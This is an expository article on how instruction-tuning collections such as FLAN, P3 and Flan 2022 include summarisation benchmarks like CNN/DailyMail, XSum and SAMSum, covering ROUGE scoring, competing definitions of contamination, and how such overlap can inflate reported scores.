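# Instruction-tuning data and summarisation benchmarks: how they overlap and what the overlap does to scores

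## Summarisation benchmarks, instruction tuning and the kinds of overlap

In automatic summarisation, a computer program writes a short text that gives the main points of a longer one. Researchers test summarisation systems on benchmarks, which are public datasets of documents, each paired with a reference summary. These datasets usually have three parts, called splits. Developers train a model on the training split, adjust its settings on the validation split, and hold back the test split to score the model on documents it was not trained on.

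Large language models complicate this arrangement. Developers first train them on a very large body of text, much of it from the web (pretraining), and often then on many tasks phrased as instructions with answers (instruction tuning). Public instruction-tuning collections, such as Flan, draw heavily on older research datasets, including summarisation benchmarks. A model may therefore have trained on a benchmark's training split, and sometimes on its test items, before it is tested. Testers may still call the test "zero-shot", meaning that the prompt contains an instruction and no examples. Whether the score is too high depends on how the benchmark was made, how the scoring works, and exactly what the training data and the benchmark have in common.

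### Three datasets and their summaries

CNN/DailyMail began as a reading comprehension dataset, which Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*. The CNN and Daily Mail websites published bullet points alongside their articles, so the researchers blanked out one name at a time in a bullet point and had a model fill the gap from the article. A year later, in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) modified the collection script to restore all of a story's bullet points in their original order, and treated them as a multi-sentence summary. They replaced names with numbered codes. The commonly used version, from See, Liu and Manning (2017) in *Get To The Point*, keeps the names. Its articles average 781 tokens (roughly, words) and its reference summaries 56. The dataset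 is split by date, with test articles from April 2015, validation articles from March 2015, and training articles from as far back as 2007.

XSum, short for "extreme summarisation", pairs each article with a one-sentence summary of what it is about. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata built it for *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018), using 226,711 archived BBC web articles from 2010 to 2017. BBC articles often open with an introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author and labelled in the page's code. The researchers removed this sentence from each article and used it as the reference summary for the remaining text. They split the articles at random, so the training and test articles come from the same outlet and the same years.

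SAMSum is the only one of the three whose makers commissioned summaries. Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues (2019, *SAMSum Corpus*) found no existing collection of messenger chats that suited them, so they had linguists invent the conversations. Language experts then wrote one summary for each. Each summary had to be short, use the third person, extract the important information and name the speakers. In one dialogue, a couple, Blair and Chuck, agree to meet their wedding planner at a restaurant, and Chuck asks about ordering the tagliatelle. The reference summary has one sentence about the meeting and another about the quality of the tagliatelle, which many competent summarisers would have left out.

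| Dataset | Text to summarise | Reference summary | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | news article | the bullet points published with it | 287,226 | 13,368 | 11,490 |
| XSum | BBC article minus its first sentence | that first sentence | 204,045 | 11,332 | 11,334 |
| SAMSum | invented chat dialogue | summary by a language expert | 14,732 | 818 | 819 |

What counts as a good summary differs between datasets. The average reference summary has 46 words in CNN, 55 in the Daily Mail and 23 in XSum. Narayan and colleagues also measured the share of two-word sequences in the references that never occur in the article. It was about 54% for CNN and the Daily Mail, whose bullet points stay fairly close to the text, and 83% for XSum.

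### How ROUGE scores a summary

The usual score is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. It counts the words, or runs of words, that a model's summary shares with the reference. A run of *n* consecutive words is an n-gram. Write $c_R(g)$ for the number of times an n-gram $g$ occurs in the reference and $c_S(g)$ for the number of times it occurs in the model's summary. Then

$$
\text{recall}_n=\frac{\sum_g \min(c_R(g),\,c_S(g))}{\sum_g c_R(g)},\qquad
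\text{precision}_n=\frac{\sum_g \min(c_R(g),\,c_S(g))}{\sum_g c_S(g)}
$$

and the score that most papers report is their harmonic mean,

$$
F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.
$$

With single words ($n=1$) this is ROUGE-1, and with pairs ($n=2$) it is ROUGE-2. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has length $\ell$, recall is $\ell$ divided by the length of the reference, precision is $\ell$ divided by the length of the model's summary, and $F_1$ is calculated as before. Papers usually multiply all of these by 100.

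Earlier work mostly reported recall, often over a fixed length of summary. Nallapati and colleagues switched to $F_1$ because full-length recall favours long summaries, and the length limits that others used to prevent this varied between datasets. Comparing ROUGE-L across papers can still mislead, because the score depends on which variant is used. For the same set of GPT-3.5 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, report 24.90 for plain ROUGE-L and 32.11 for a variant that takes sentence boundaries into account.

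Suppose the reference is "council delays new school until 2026". Here are three invented summaries with their $F_1$ scores:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| council delays new school to 2026 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| opening of the school is put back to 2026 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| council delays new school until 2026 after builder of first phase collapses | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

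The top summary shares five of its six words with the six-word reference, so precision and recall are both 5/6. "Opening of the school is put back to 2026" has nine words and shares two of them, "school" and "2026", so precision is 2/9, recall is 2/6, and $F_1$ is 0.27. That summary leaves out the council, but including it, as in "council puts back opening of the school to 2026", raises $F_1$ only to 0.40. The longest summary contains the whole reference plus a reason for the delay, and the extra words lower its score by a third of the maximum.

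A model can therefore raise its ROUGE score without making its summaries more accurate or useful, by learning a dataset's habits. For example, it might learn that the dataset's headlines use "delays" rather than "puts back", name whoever made the decision, and stop after six words.

On CNN/DailyMail, See and colleagues got a ROUGE-1 of 40.34 by copying the first three sentences of each article, which beat their best model's 39.53. On XSum, Narayan and colleagues got only 16.30 by copying the first sentence left after the reference summary was removed from the article. If copying the opening is any worse for summarising BBC news than CNN news, the difference is not nearly that large. The gap arises mostly because XSum's references don't repeat the text below them.

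Human judgements are consistent with this. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared BRIO, a summarisation model with separate versions tuned on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, with a version of GPT-3 that was given only an instruction and a target number of sentences. On XSum test articles, BRIO had a ROUGE-1 of 49.66 and GPT-3 had 28.78. The researchers also showed people summaries of 100 new BBC articles from BRIO, GPT-3 and a third model. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was among the best for 57% of the articles and BRIO's for 20%. The scores and votes come from different articles, and all three annotators agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the new ones. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the 21-point gap is due to style, but it makes the gap very hard to interpret as a difference in quality.

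The XSum version of BRIO was also trained only on articles missing their first sentence, because of how XSum was constructed. When given complete articles, it produced very poor output about 30% of the time, in one case little more than a picture credit. Goyal and colleagues had to replace those summaries before the human comparison.

Gliwa and colleagues found a similar mismatch when comparing dialogue and news summaries. Two linguists rated model summaries from −1 (poor) to 1 (good). The dialogue summaries had a higher average ROUGE-1 than the news summaries (43.53 against 39.76) but a much lower average rating (−0.50 against 0.18).

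### Instruction tuning and three kinds of overlap

Instruction tuning starts from a mixture, a collection of many datasets that its makers have put into instruction form and sample from together. For a summarisation dataset, a template joins each article to a request such as "Summarize the above article in 3 sentences", and the reference summary becomes the answer. Training then adjusts the model to make that answer more probable, token by token. If the reference consists of the tokens $w^*_1,\dots,w^*_T$, the usual quantity to minimise is

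$$
\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P\!\left(w^*_t \mid \text{instruction},\ \text{article},\ w^*_1,\dots,w^*_{t-1}\right).
$$

See and colleagues used this same loss, without the instruction, to train an ordinary summariser in 2017 (their best model added a penalty against repetition). The mixture is meant to do more than teach summarisation. With enough different tasks in it, a model gets better at following instructions in general, including for tasks outside the mixture. But for every summarisation dataset in the mixture, the training target is the exact wording of the references, and ROUGE gives higher scores to summaries that match a reference's exact wording.

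An instruction-tuning mixture or a pretraining corpus can share a benchmark's test items, its training split, or only its type of task.

Test-item leakage occurs when training data contains a benchmark's reference summaries, with or without the test articles. XSum is exposed to it by design because its reference summaries are the introductory sentences of BBC articles. A web crawl that includes a page from the test split therefore includes both the article and its summary, even if nobody has copied the dataset. SAMSum's dialogues had not appeared anywhere before the dataset was released, so its test items can leak only through copies of the dataset or text derived from it. Goyal and colleagues ran their human study on articles from 2022 because the standard test sets predate 2020 and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-3's training data included them.

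Test data can also enter a tuning mixture through a clerical error. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses a recent case outside summarisation. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has no training split, but its publishers distribute the whole evaluation set as a single split labelled "train" by default. The developers' software selected splits by name, so it put the test questions into the training data.

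Training-split exposure means training on a benchmark's training split but not on its test items. The standard summarisation example is T0, an early instruction-tuned model whose training mixture included CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Such a model has no direct access to the reference summary for any test article, but it has trained on many others of the same kind. XSum's random split may also expose some test content, because one BBC report on an event can fall in the training split and another in the test split. Developers still train on these splits openly and for good reason. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes how OLMo 2's developers included the training split of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the post-training mixture and reserved the test split for evaluation.

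With task exposure, the training data contain other datasets for the same type of task. T0's training mixture, for example, included news summaries but none from Newsroom, another news summarisation dataset. This sort of exposure can raise or lower scores. Gliwa and colleagues trained several models on SAMSum alone and then on SAMSum plus CNN/DailyMail. Adding the news data raised a Transformer's ROUGE-1 on SAMSum from 36.62 to 41.91, but lowered that of a pointer-generator network, the older design of See and colleagues, from 38.55 to 35.04. These models were small by later standards and were also trained on SAMSum's training split, so the results are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a modern system.

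One model can have all three kinds of overlap with the same benchmark, and a typical score doesn't reveal which of them contributed.

### The dispute over "contamination"

Researchers agree that training on test items together with their answers is contamination. They disagree about nearly everything else that the word might cover.

Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, use "contamination" broadly, for any breach of the control over data that an experiment requires, and divide it into three types. Guideline contamination is exposure to the instructions that a dataset's annotators followed. For SAMSum, exposure to the published rules about length, third person and speakers' names would count. Raw-text contamination is exposure to the original documents before annotation, and annotation contamination is exposure to the labels, which in summarisation are the reference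 summaries. This scheme fits the news datasets less well. XSum's summaries were not added later by annotators, so the "raw" BBC page already includes the label.

Sainz and colleagues also make annotation contamination depend on the split. If a model has trained on the test split, the experiment is invalid. If it has trained only on the training or development (validation) split, comparisons with other models that used the same data remain fair, but claims of zero-shot or few-shot performance do not stand. (Few-shot means that the model gets a handful of examples.)

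Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, call the inclusion of training examples for a task "task contamination" and reserve "test data contamination" for test examples with labels. They call an evaluation zero-shot only if the model has seen no examples of the task, whether from the benchmark in question or elsewhere. Taken literally, this rules out the term "zero-shot summarisation" for any model whose training mixture contains even one summarisation dataset, which covers a large share of instruction-tuned models.

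Palavalli and colleagues, by contrast, define contamination as "any leakage of information that provides a signal for the correct ..." of at least one test example. This includes a leaked summary without its article, a paraphrase of the reference, or, in a book-summarisation test, a different summary of the same book. But they say tuning on a dataset's training split is "clearly not contamination". They class it as prior task understanding, along with training on related datasets, and concede that such understanding may break the assumption behind a zero-shot claim. They also generally don't count test articles without summaries as contamination, though they expect those to help a model somewhat.

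Palavalli and colleagues are closer to Sainz and colleagues on the practical question than their different terms suggest. They say that annotation contamination, as Sainz and colleagues use the term, "equates to" their own definition. That is true only for the test split, because Sainz and colleagues also apply the term to the training split.

Later papers still disagree about what counts as contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) includes exact copies of test examples, examples with the same meaning, and "domain-level contamination", which covers training on one random split of a benchmark and testing on another. Training on XSum's training split and testing on its test split would therefore count. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues for a different broad definition, which covers paraphrases, solution fragments, discussions and synthetic data that point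 towards the right answer. Palavalli and colleagues could accept most of that list. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) uses the term only for leaked evaluation items and treats it as normal in general-purpose instruction tuning for tuning tasks to be related to test tasks.

The choice of definition changes the numbers, because it changes the model that serves as the point of comparison. *When Benchmarks Leak* expresses inflation as an inequality,

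$$
\text{Perf}(f_{\text{con}},D_{\text{test}})>\text{Perf}(f_{\text{clean}},D_{\text{test}}),
$$

where $f_{\text{con}}$ is the contaminated model, $f_{\text{clean}}$ is a clean one and $D_{\text{test}}$ is the benchmark. Imagine a model that trained on XSum's training split and, by accident, on some of its test items, and that scores 45. An otherwise identical model without the test items scores 44, and another without any XSum data scores 35. On the narrow definition the clean model is the one with 44, and inflation is 1 point. On the domain-level definition the clean model is the one with 35, and inflation is 10. Both figures are correct. The first bears on how well the model summarises unseen BBC articles after practice on BBC articles, and the second on how well it would match XSum's references from an instruction alone.

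The narrow usage makes it easier to keep those questions apart, so "contamination" here means overlap that gives a model information about the answers to particular test items. This includes test-item leakage, paraphrased references and other summaries of test articles. Training-split exposure and task exposure are referred to by those names, and "overlap" covers anything that training data and a benchmark share. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt gives an instruction without examples, regardless of what the model was trained on. "Inflation" is the amount by which a score exceeds what the same model would have scored without the overlap, so an inflation figure is hard to interpret without knowing which overlap the comparison removes.

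## How summarisation datasets enter Flan and other public mixtures

Existing research datasets are the easiest source of tasks with answers, and several groups converted them into instruction form in 2021 and 2022. They mostly chose the same datasets, and later groups merged the converted collections. A benchmark like CNN/DailyMail can therefore enter a model's training data by several routes, and for some of them the documentation doesn't make clear which splits were included.

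### The first FLAN mixture

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested whether training a model on many kinds of instruction helps it with kinds it hasn't seen. They took 62 public datasets from TensorFlow Datasets, a library of research data in a standard format, and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task. Summarisation was the largest cluster, with eleven datasets. The counts below come from an unofficial copy of the mixture on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data.

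| Dataset | Contents | Training examples in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| AESLC | emails and their subject lines | 13,187 |
| AG News | short news items with headlines and topic labels | 108,497 |
| CNN/DailyMail | news articles and their bullet points | 259,607 |
| Gigaword | opening sentences of news reports and their headlines | 1,853,123 |
| Multi-News | groups of articles on one event, with a summary of each group | 40,646 |
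| Newsroom | news articles and the publishers' own summaries | 900,966 |
| Opinion Abstracts (iDebate) | debating arguments and the claim they support | 1,554 |
| Opinion Abstracts (Rotten Tomatoes) | film reviews and a statement of the critics' consensus | 2,908 |
| SAMSum | invented chats and their summaries | 13,232 |
| WikiLingua (English) | how-to guides and their summaries | 89,452 |
| XSum | BBC articles and their removed first sentences | 184,162 |

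The researchers wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. Most ask for the dataset's usual task, but up to three reverse it. For example, the usual task for a sentiment dataset is to say whether a film review is positive, and a reversed template asks for a film review instead. For summarisation, a reversed template would supply the summary and ask for the article. The software picked a template at random for each example, so at least about 70% of the examples from any dataset kept the original direction.

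For evaluation, Wei and colleagues used a dataset's labelled test set if the library had one. Otherwise they tested on the validation set and took a new development set out of the training data. CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SAMSum all have labelled test sets, so FLAN's training examples for them should come only from the training splits. The copy of each dataset on Hugging Face has about 90% as many examples as its training split, so the counts give no sign that other splits were added, although they can't show which articles are included.

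The researchers also limited each dataset to 30,000 training examples, which is 10.4% of CNN/DailyMail's training split and 14.7% of XSum's. The limit didn't affect SAMSum because its training split is smaller than that.

During training, the software drew examples at random from all the datasets, in proportion to their size up to a maximum of 3,000. If dataset $i$ has $n_i$ training examples, its share of the draws is

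$$
p_i=\frac{\min(n_i,\,3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\,3000)}.
$$

A dataset gains no weight from examples beyond the first 3,000, though the software can still sample them. SAMSum and CNN/DailyMail therefore got equal shares, although they differ greatly in size. If all 62 datasets had at least 3,000 examples, each would supply 1.6% of the mixture, and the eleven summarisation datasets would together supply 17.7%.

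The real share depends partly on which datasets have fewer than 3,000 examples. The two Opinion Abstracts datasets do, which lowers summarisation's share. Ten entries from other clusters also do, which raises it; one of them has only 165 examples. The copy on Hugging Face has 70 entries instead of 62, partly because it lists the parts of some datasets separately. Applying the formula to those 70 gives summarisation 31,462 out of 188,000, or 16.7%.

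Summarisation made up a different share of the training data for the models that Wei and colleagues tested, because each model was trained without the cluster it would be tested on. For the tests of natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they left out the seven inference datasets and three paraphrase datasets, which they considered too similar. That left 52 datasets and raised summarisation's share to about 21%.

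These figures are shares of examples, and they understate summarisation's share of the text FLAN was trained to produce. The answer to an inference question is often a single word, whereas the average CNN/DailyMail reference has 56 words. Only a few other clusters, such as translation, have answers of similar length, so summaries probably made up well over a sixth of that text.

However, FLAN trained only lightly on any one dataset. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens. CNN/DailyMail supplied 1.6% of the examples drawn, so for each of its 30,000 permitted articles to come up once, the average example in the mixture would have had to be at most about 130 tokens long. CNN/DailyMail articles average 781 tokens, and several other datasets also have long passages, so the model probably saw only some of the 30,000. SAMSum was drawn equally often but had half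 as many examples, so each of its dialogues was about twice as likely to come up.

Wei and colleagues did not test FLAN on summarisation, leaving that for future work because the average input in most summarisation datasets exceeds the model's 1,024-token input limit. They therefore had no reason to hold out the summarisation cluster, and every model in their main results trained on it. By their own rule, a dataset counts as unseen only if no dataset from the same cluster was in the training data, so no summarisation dataset is unseen for these models, even one outside the eleven. This doesn't affect their published results, but later XSum scores from these models are not zero-shot in that strict sense.

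Later users may also have trained their models on much more of each benchmark. The copy on Hugging Face doesn't apply Wei and colleagues' limit of 30,000 examples, so it has more than eight times as many CNN/DailyMail examples as they used. Readers who know only that a model "was tuned on Flan" can therefore tell which benchmarks were in its training data, but very little about how many examples of each were used.

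### P3, T0 and the splits that travel with the prompts

P3, the Public Pool of Prompts, appeared in October 2021, a month after FLAN. Volunteers wrote its prompts, and T0 is the best-known model trained on them. The summarisation datasets in T0's training mixture were CNN/DailyMail, Gigaword, Multi-News, SAMSum and XSum, all of which are also in FLAN. What counts as summarisation varies a little between the collections. FLAN puts AG News in its summarisation cluster, while most of P3's prompts for that dataset are for identifying an article's topic.

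P3 treats every combination of a dataset and a prompt as a separate task. Its list of tasks and split sizes on Hugging Face has nine for CNN/DailyMail. Some prompts ask for two or three sentences or an outline, while others reverse the task and ask for a story. Each task has its own copy of the training split, with 287,113 examples (113 fewer than See and colleagues reported), so this one benchmark supplies about 2.6 million formatted training examples. Gigaword also has nine prompts, and Multi-News has six.

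T0's developers limited large datasets less strictly than Wei and colleagues did. They reduced a dataset's weight only if it had more than 500,000 examples. This affected Gigaword, which has 3.8 million, but not CNN/DailyMail. CNN/DailyMail therefore far outweighed SAMSum in T0's mixture, whereas the two had equal weight in FLAN.

P3 also stores the validation and test splits. Each of the nine CNN/DailyMail tasks includes all 11,490 test articles, so the repository holds 103,410 test examples already formatted as prompts and answers. T0's developers trained on the training splits, and the presence of the other splits doesn't suggest otherwise, since evaluation also requires formatted examples. But a developer who trains on all of P3's files combined could easily include, by accident, every CNN/DailyMail test summary under nine different prompts. A software error not much more complicated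 than this put GPQA's questions into a tuning mixture.

### Super-NaturalInstructions and the problem of unrecorded splits

Super-NaturalInstructions, from April 2022, has many more tasks and is harder to audit. Contributors supplied about 1,600 tasks with some 5 million examples, or roughly 3,100 per task. Many contributors adapted existing datasets, including CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SAMSum.

The collection is split into training and test sets by task rather than by example. This suits its purpose of testing whether a model can follow instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't keep the source benchmarks' test examples out of the training set. Each task file contains a definition, some worked examples and a list of inputs and outputs. It names the source dataset but has no field for the split that an example came from. No rule of the collection prevented a contributor from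 building a training task from XSum's test articles.

Some contributors probably did use evaluation items, at least outside summarisation. The collection has tasks based on individual exams from MMLU, a benchmark of 57 multiple-choice exams. MMLU provides only five practice questions for each exam, and all its other questions are in the validation and test sets. Tasks built on single exams must therefore consist almost entirely of questions meant for evaluation.

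The documentation doesn't show whether Super-NaturalInstructions includes test items from XSum, CNN/DailyMail or SAMSum. These datasets have large training splits, so contributors had no need to use the test items, and a contributor who took the first available file would usually have got the training split. This makes test-item leakage less likely than for MMLU, but ruling it out would require comparing each task with the original test files. Until then, it seems wrong to say that a model tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions was trained on "only the training splits" of these benchmarks.

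### Flan 2022 and the exception for MMLU

By late 2022, Google researchers had merged these collections into a new one. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, describe how, and also count how much of each earlier collection ended up in it:

| Collection | Released | Tasks | Of these, in Flan 2022 | Examples | Models tuned on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN 2021 | September 2021 | 62 | 62 | 4.4 million | Flan-LaMDA |
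| P3 | October 2021 | 62 | 62 | 12 million | T0 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | April 2022 | 1,613 | 1,556 | 5 million | Tk-Instruct |
| Flan 2022 | October 2022 | 1,836 | – | 15 million | Flan-T5, Flan-PaLM |
| xP3 | November 2022 | 71 | 53 | 81 million | BLOOMZ, mT0 |
| OPT-IML Bench | December 2022 | 2,207 | about 2,067 | 18 million | OPT-IML |

Longpre and colleagues call these numbers estimates because each group counts tasks differently. CNN/DailyMail counts as one task in FLAN 2021, however many templates it has, while one dataset may become several tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions. The example counts are also uncertain. Wei and colleagues trained on 62 datasets of at most 30,000 examples each, which gives at most 1.86 million examples, so the 4.4 million listed for FLAN 2021 must describe something other than their training data.

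Flan 2022 also adds tasks for dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning. Some of its prompts contain two, three or five solved examples before the one the model has to answer. In a summarisation task, each solved example would add another article and its reference summary.

P3 and FLAN 2021 share many datasets, so Flan 2022 includes only the part of P3 that FLAN 2021 lacked. FLAN 2021 already had all five of T0's summarisation datasets, so P3 should not have added second copies of them. Super-NaturalInstructions could have, because Flan 2022 includes nearly all of its tasks. An XSum article may therefore appear in Flan 2022 twice, with different instructions, and only one of the copies has a documented split.

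About 46% of the sampling weight went to an enlarged version of FLAN 2021, 28% to P3 and 25% to Super-NaturalInstructions. If summarisation kept its share of roughly 17% within the FLAN 2021 part, summarisation data from that part would make up about 8% of the whole mixture. That part's true contribution is probably smaller, because the enlarged version includes the new dialogue and programming tasks, but Super-NaturalInstructions also adds some summarisation.

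To choose the weights, Longpre and colleagues left out one source at a time and measured the effect on test scores. Leaving out FLAN 2021 lowered scores the most, reducing average accuracy on eight question-answering and inference datasets from 64.9 to 55.3. All eight are in the Flan 2022 training data, so at least part of that drop must come from losing training data from the datasets being tested. They then set the final weights with the help of what they call "practitioner's intuition". None of the benchmarks in these comparisons tests summarisation, so no summarisation score influenced the weights.

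The researchers kept MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, out of the training data because they wanted to use them as tests on unseen material. For MMLU, this meant removing tasks that Super-NaturalInstructions would otherwise have brought in. They did nothing similar for summarisation. By their count, Flan 2022 includes all 62 of the FLAN 2021 tasks, including the eleven summarisation datasets.

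It was reasonable for the makers of this training set to exclude the benchmarks they intended to report and use everything else. But this makes a benchmark "held-out" only relative to one group's plans, and readers can't tell from a model's name which of its scores are on held-out benchmarks. Flan-T5's developers deliberately excluded MMLU from its training data and deliberately included XSum.

Using a model trained on another developer's mixture does little to avoid exposure to summarisation datasets. OPT-IML, which researchers at Meta assembled separately, shares about 94% of its tasks with Flan 2022. Longpre and colleagues also found that OPT-IML includes nearly all Flan 2022 tasks in some form. A comparison of Flan-T5 with an OPT-IML model on CNN/DailyMail is therefore between two exposed models. It may still be reasonably fair, although the amounts of exposure differ. P3, for example,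 has 45% of the weight in OPT-IML and 28% in Flan 2022.

### Translated mixtures and "base" models

xP3 extends P3 to dozens of languages. It keeps the English summarisation datasets and adds multilingual ones, among them WikiLingua and XL-Sum, which covers 44 languages. XL-Sum's articles come from the BBC, like XSum's, so a model tuned on xP3 gets BBC summaries from two datasets.

xP3 also contains a documented case of training on evaluation data. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, list one benchmark for it, the translation benchmark FLORES, and note that the collection used validation data for training. FLORES has no training split. Anyone who wanted FLORES-style translation in a tuning mixture had to take it from the parts intended for evaluation. Benchmarks like this are at greater risk than CNN/DailyMail or XSum,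 where the training split is both larger and easier to find.

Cohere's research lab and a large group of volunteers released the Aya Collection, a multilingual dataset, in 2024. It includes machine translations of CNN/DailyMail and several parts of Flan into about a hundred languages. A model could learn from these which parts of a story CNN's bullet points cover without seeing the English wording. This would probably help it on the English benchmark, though less than English training data would, at least as measured by ROUGE. A search for shared English text would not detect this overlap.

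Developers now also include Flan and similar collections in pretraining data, so a "base" model, one without any instruction tuning, may have been trained on them. Longpre and colleagues list two earlier examples among the collections from 2021 and 2022, ExMix and the set used to train the Chinese-English model GLM-130B. Flan 2022 includes 72 of ExMix's 107 tasks and 65 of the 77 in the GLM-130B set.

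The clearest later case is OLMo 2, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI publish their training data. Late in pretraining they switched to a smaller, higher-quality mix (a stage known as mid-training) that included about 17 billion tokens of Flan. They kept Flan in the mid-training mix of its successor, OLMo 3. For OLMo 2 they used a decontaminated version of Flan, which leaves out examples that matched their evaluation benchmarks. Those benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and don't include CNN/DailyMail, XSum or SAMSum. Even if they had included these datasets, removing matches with test items would have left the training splits in place, because a training article doesn't normally match a test article.

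This undermines the natural way to measure training-split exposure, comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version. If the base model's mid-training data included Flan, both models were trained on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and the difference between their scores mostly reflects other things, such as how reliably each follows a request for a summary. The comparison only works if the base model's training data are known. Most developers publish far less about their data than the Allen Institute does, so it's hard to say how often base models are trained on Flan.

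These collections are still in use. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, from November 2026, discusses FLAN, T0's prompts and Aya as sources for current tuning mixtures, and describes the duplication that merging causes. For instance, the question-answering dataset BoolQ is in both FLAN and the older benchmark collection SuperGLUE. The paper proposes a sampling method that makes very similar tasks compete for weight, so two copies of a dataset would tend to share one allocation. This would reduce accidental over-exposure, but the model would still train on the dataset.

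### What the CONDA register records

CONDA, a 2024 workshop on data contamination, set up a public database where readers can look for evidence that a model was trained on a benchmark. Contributors name a model or training corpus and an evaluation dataset, estimate what percentage of each split is in the corpus or the model's training data, and link to their evidence. The report on the database covers 566 entries from 23 contributors, as of June 2024.

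The register's totals are inconsistent. Sainz and colleagues count 432 "contamination events" and 144 cases without contamination, which add up to 576, not 566. Their abstract gives 91 contaminated sources, but the body of the report gives 42 sources and 91 datasets. They also warn that the entries are hardly comparable because the evidence comes from such different methods. It's best to treat the register as an index to the underlying evidence and not to draw conclusions from its statistics.

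The report's entry for FLAN lists fourteen evaluation sets, including TriviaQA, SQuAD, HellaSwag and a translation benchmark, but no summarisation dataset. The report describes the entry as covering "models fine-tuned with FLAN data". It would be easy but wrong to conclude that the Flan mixture leaks the test sets of these fourteen benchmarks, or that it is clean for summarisation.

All fourteen also appear in an appendix where Wei and colleagues checked for overlap, which is almost certainly the entry's source. They searched the pretraining corpus of LaMDA-PT, the model they started from, for runs of about 13 words from test items, and did not search the instruction-tuning mixture. They checked only benchmarks that OpenAI had also checked for GPT-3, none of which was a summarisation dataset. The register's entry has no summarisation datasets because nobody looked for them. The results also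 don't carry over to Flan-T5, because it started from T5, which had a different pretraining corpus.

The entry's threshold for contamination is also very low, since the register counts anything above 0%. For Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, Wei and colleagues found matches for 2 of 1,267 items. For SQuAD, they found matches for nearly all items, but almost always in the background passage alone. Both the question and the answer matched in only five of 11,153 cases. Most of these SQuAD items are therefore not contaminated in the narrow sense of exposing information about the answers.

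Elsewhere, the register lists XSum for four large web-based corpora, including C4, and SAMSum for one of them, RedPajama v2. T5 was pretrained on C4, so Flan-T5's pretraining data may include some of XSum's validation or test items. Its tuning mixture also includes XSum training articles. CNN/DailyMail appears in neither of the report's two tables, although every mixture in this history that includes summarisation draws on it.

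A register like this can be accurate and still miss training-split exposure. FLAN trained on up to 30,000 CNN/DailyMail training articles and, as far as the documentation shows, on none of the test articles. If so, the register would correctly record 0% contamination for the test split. Contributors can also report the training split, but only 20 of the 432 events concern one, and the report's tables show only development and test sets. Contributors also had little incentive to report it, since they were looking for leaks, and developers who train on a training split usually say so in their own papers.

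For the mixtures descended from Flan, the lists of training datasets in those papers are a better guide than the register to whether a summarisation score is strictly zero-shot. The lists can't rule out test-item leakage, particularly through Super-NaturalInstructions, and they don't help with models whose developers don't publish such lists.

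## Scores on datasets a model was tuned on and datasets it was not

If training on a benchmark's examples raises a model's score, the model should do better on datasets in its tuning mixture than on similar datasets outside it. Raw scores alone can't show this, because some datasets have references that are easier to match. A second model that trained on none of the datasets gives a rough measure of how hard each one is. The clearest such comparison for summarisation is from 2022.

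### T0 and GPT-3 on four sets of news articles

Besides BRIO and GPT-3, Goyal and colleagues tested T0, the model trained on P3's prompts. They took 500 test articles from each of CNN, the Daily Mail, XSum and Newsroom. T0 had trained on CNN/DailyMail and XSum but not on Newsroom. They used the text-davinci-002 version of GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI had not published. OpenAI had tuned the previous version on requests written by customers and paid labellers. Some of these requests were for summaries but, as far as Goyal and colleagues knew, none came from the standard datasets.

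| Test articles | In T0's mixture? | T0, ROUGE-L | GPT-3, ROUGE-L | T0's lead | Lead minus Newsroom's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | yes | 28.46 | 24.71 | +3.75 | 4.52 |
| Daily Mail | yes | 33.95 | 28.08 | +5.87 | 6.64 |
| XSum | yes | 35.84 | 20.60 | +15.24 | 16.01 |
| Newsroom | no | 21.41 | 22.18 | −0.77 | – |

T0 leads wherever it had trained on the dataset, and is slightly behind where it had not. Some of each lead might exist without any overlap, if T0 were simply better than GPT-3 at matching news references. The Newsroom gap is an estimate of that part, and the last column of the table subtracts it. If $S(m,d)$ is the score of model $m$ on dataset $d$, the estimated effect of training on $d$ is

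$$
\big[S(\text{T0},d)-S(\text{GPT-3},d)\big]-\big[S(\text{T0},\text{Newsroom})-S(\text{GPT-3},\text{Newsroom})\big].
$$

For XSum this gives 15.24 − (−0.77) = 16.01 points. The calculation assumes that, without the training, T0's lead over GPT-3 would have been the same on every dataset.

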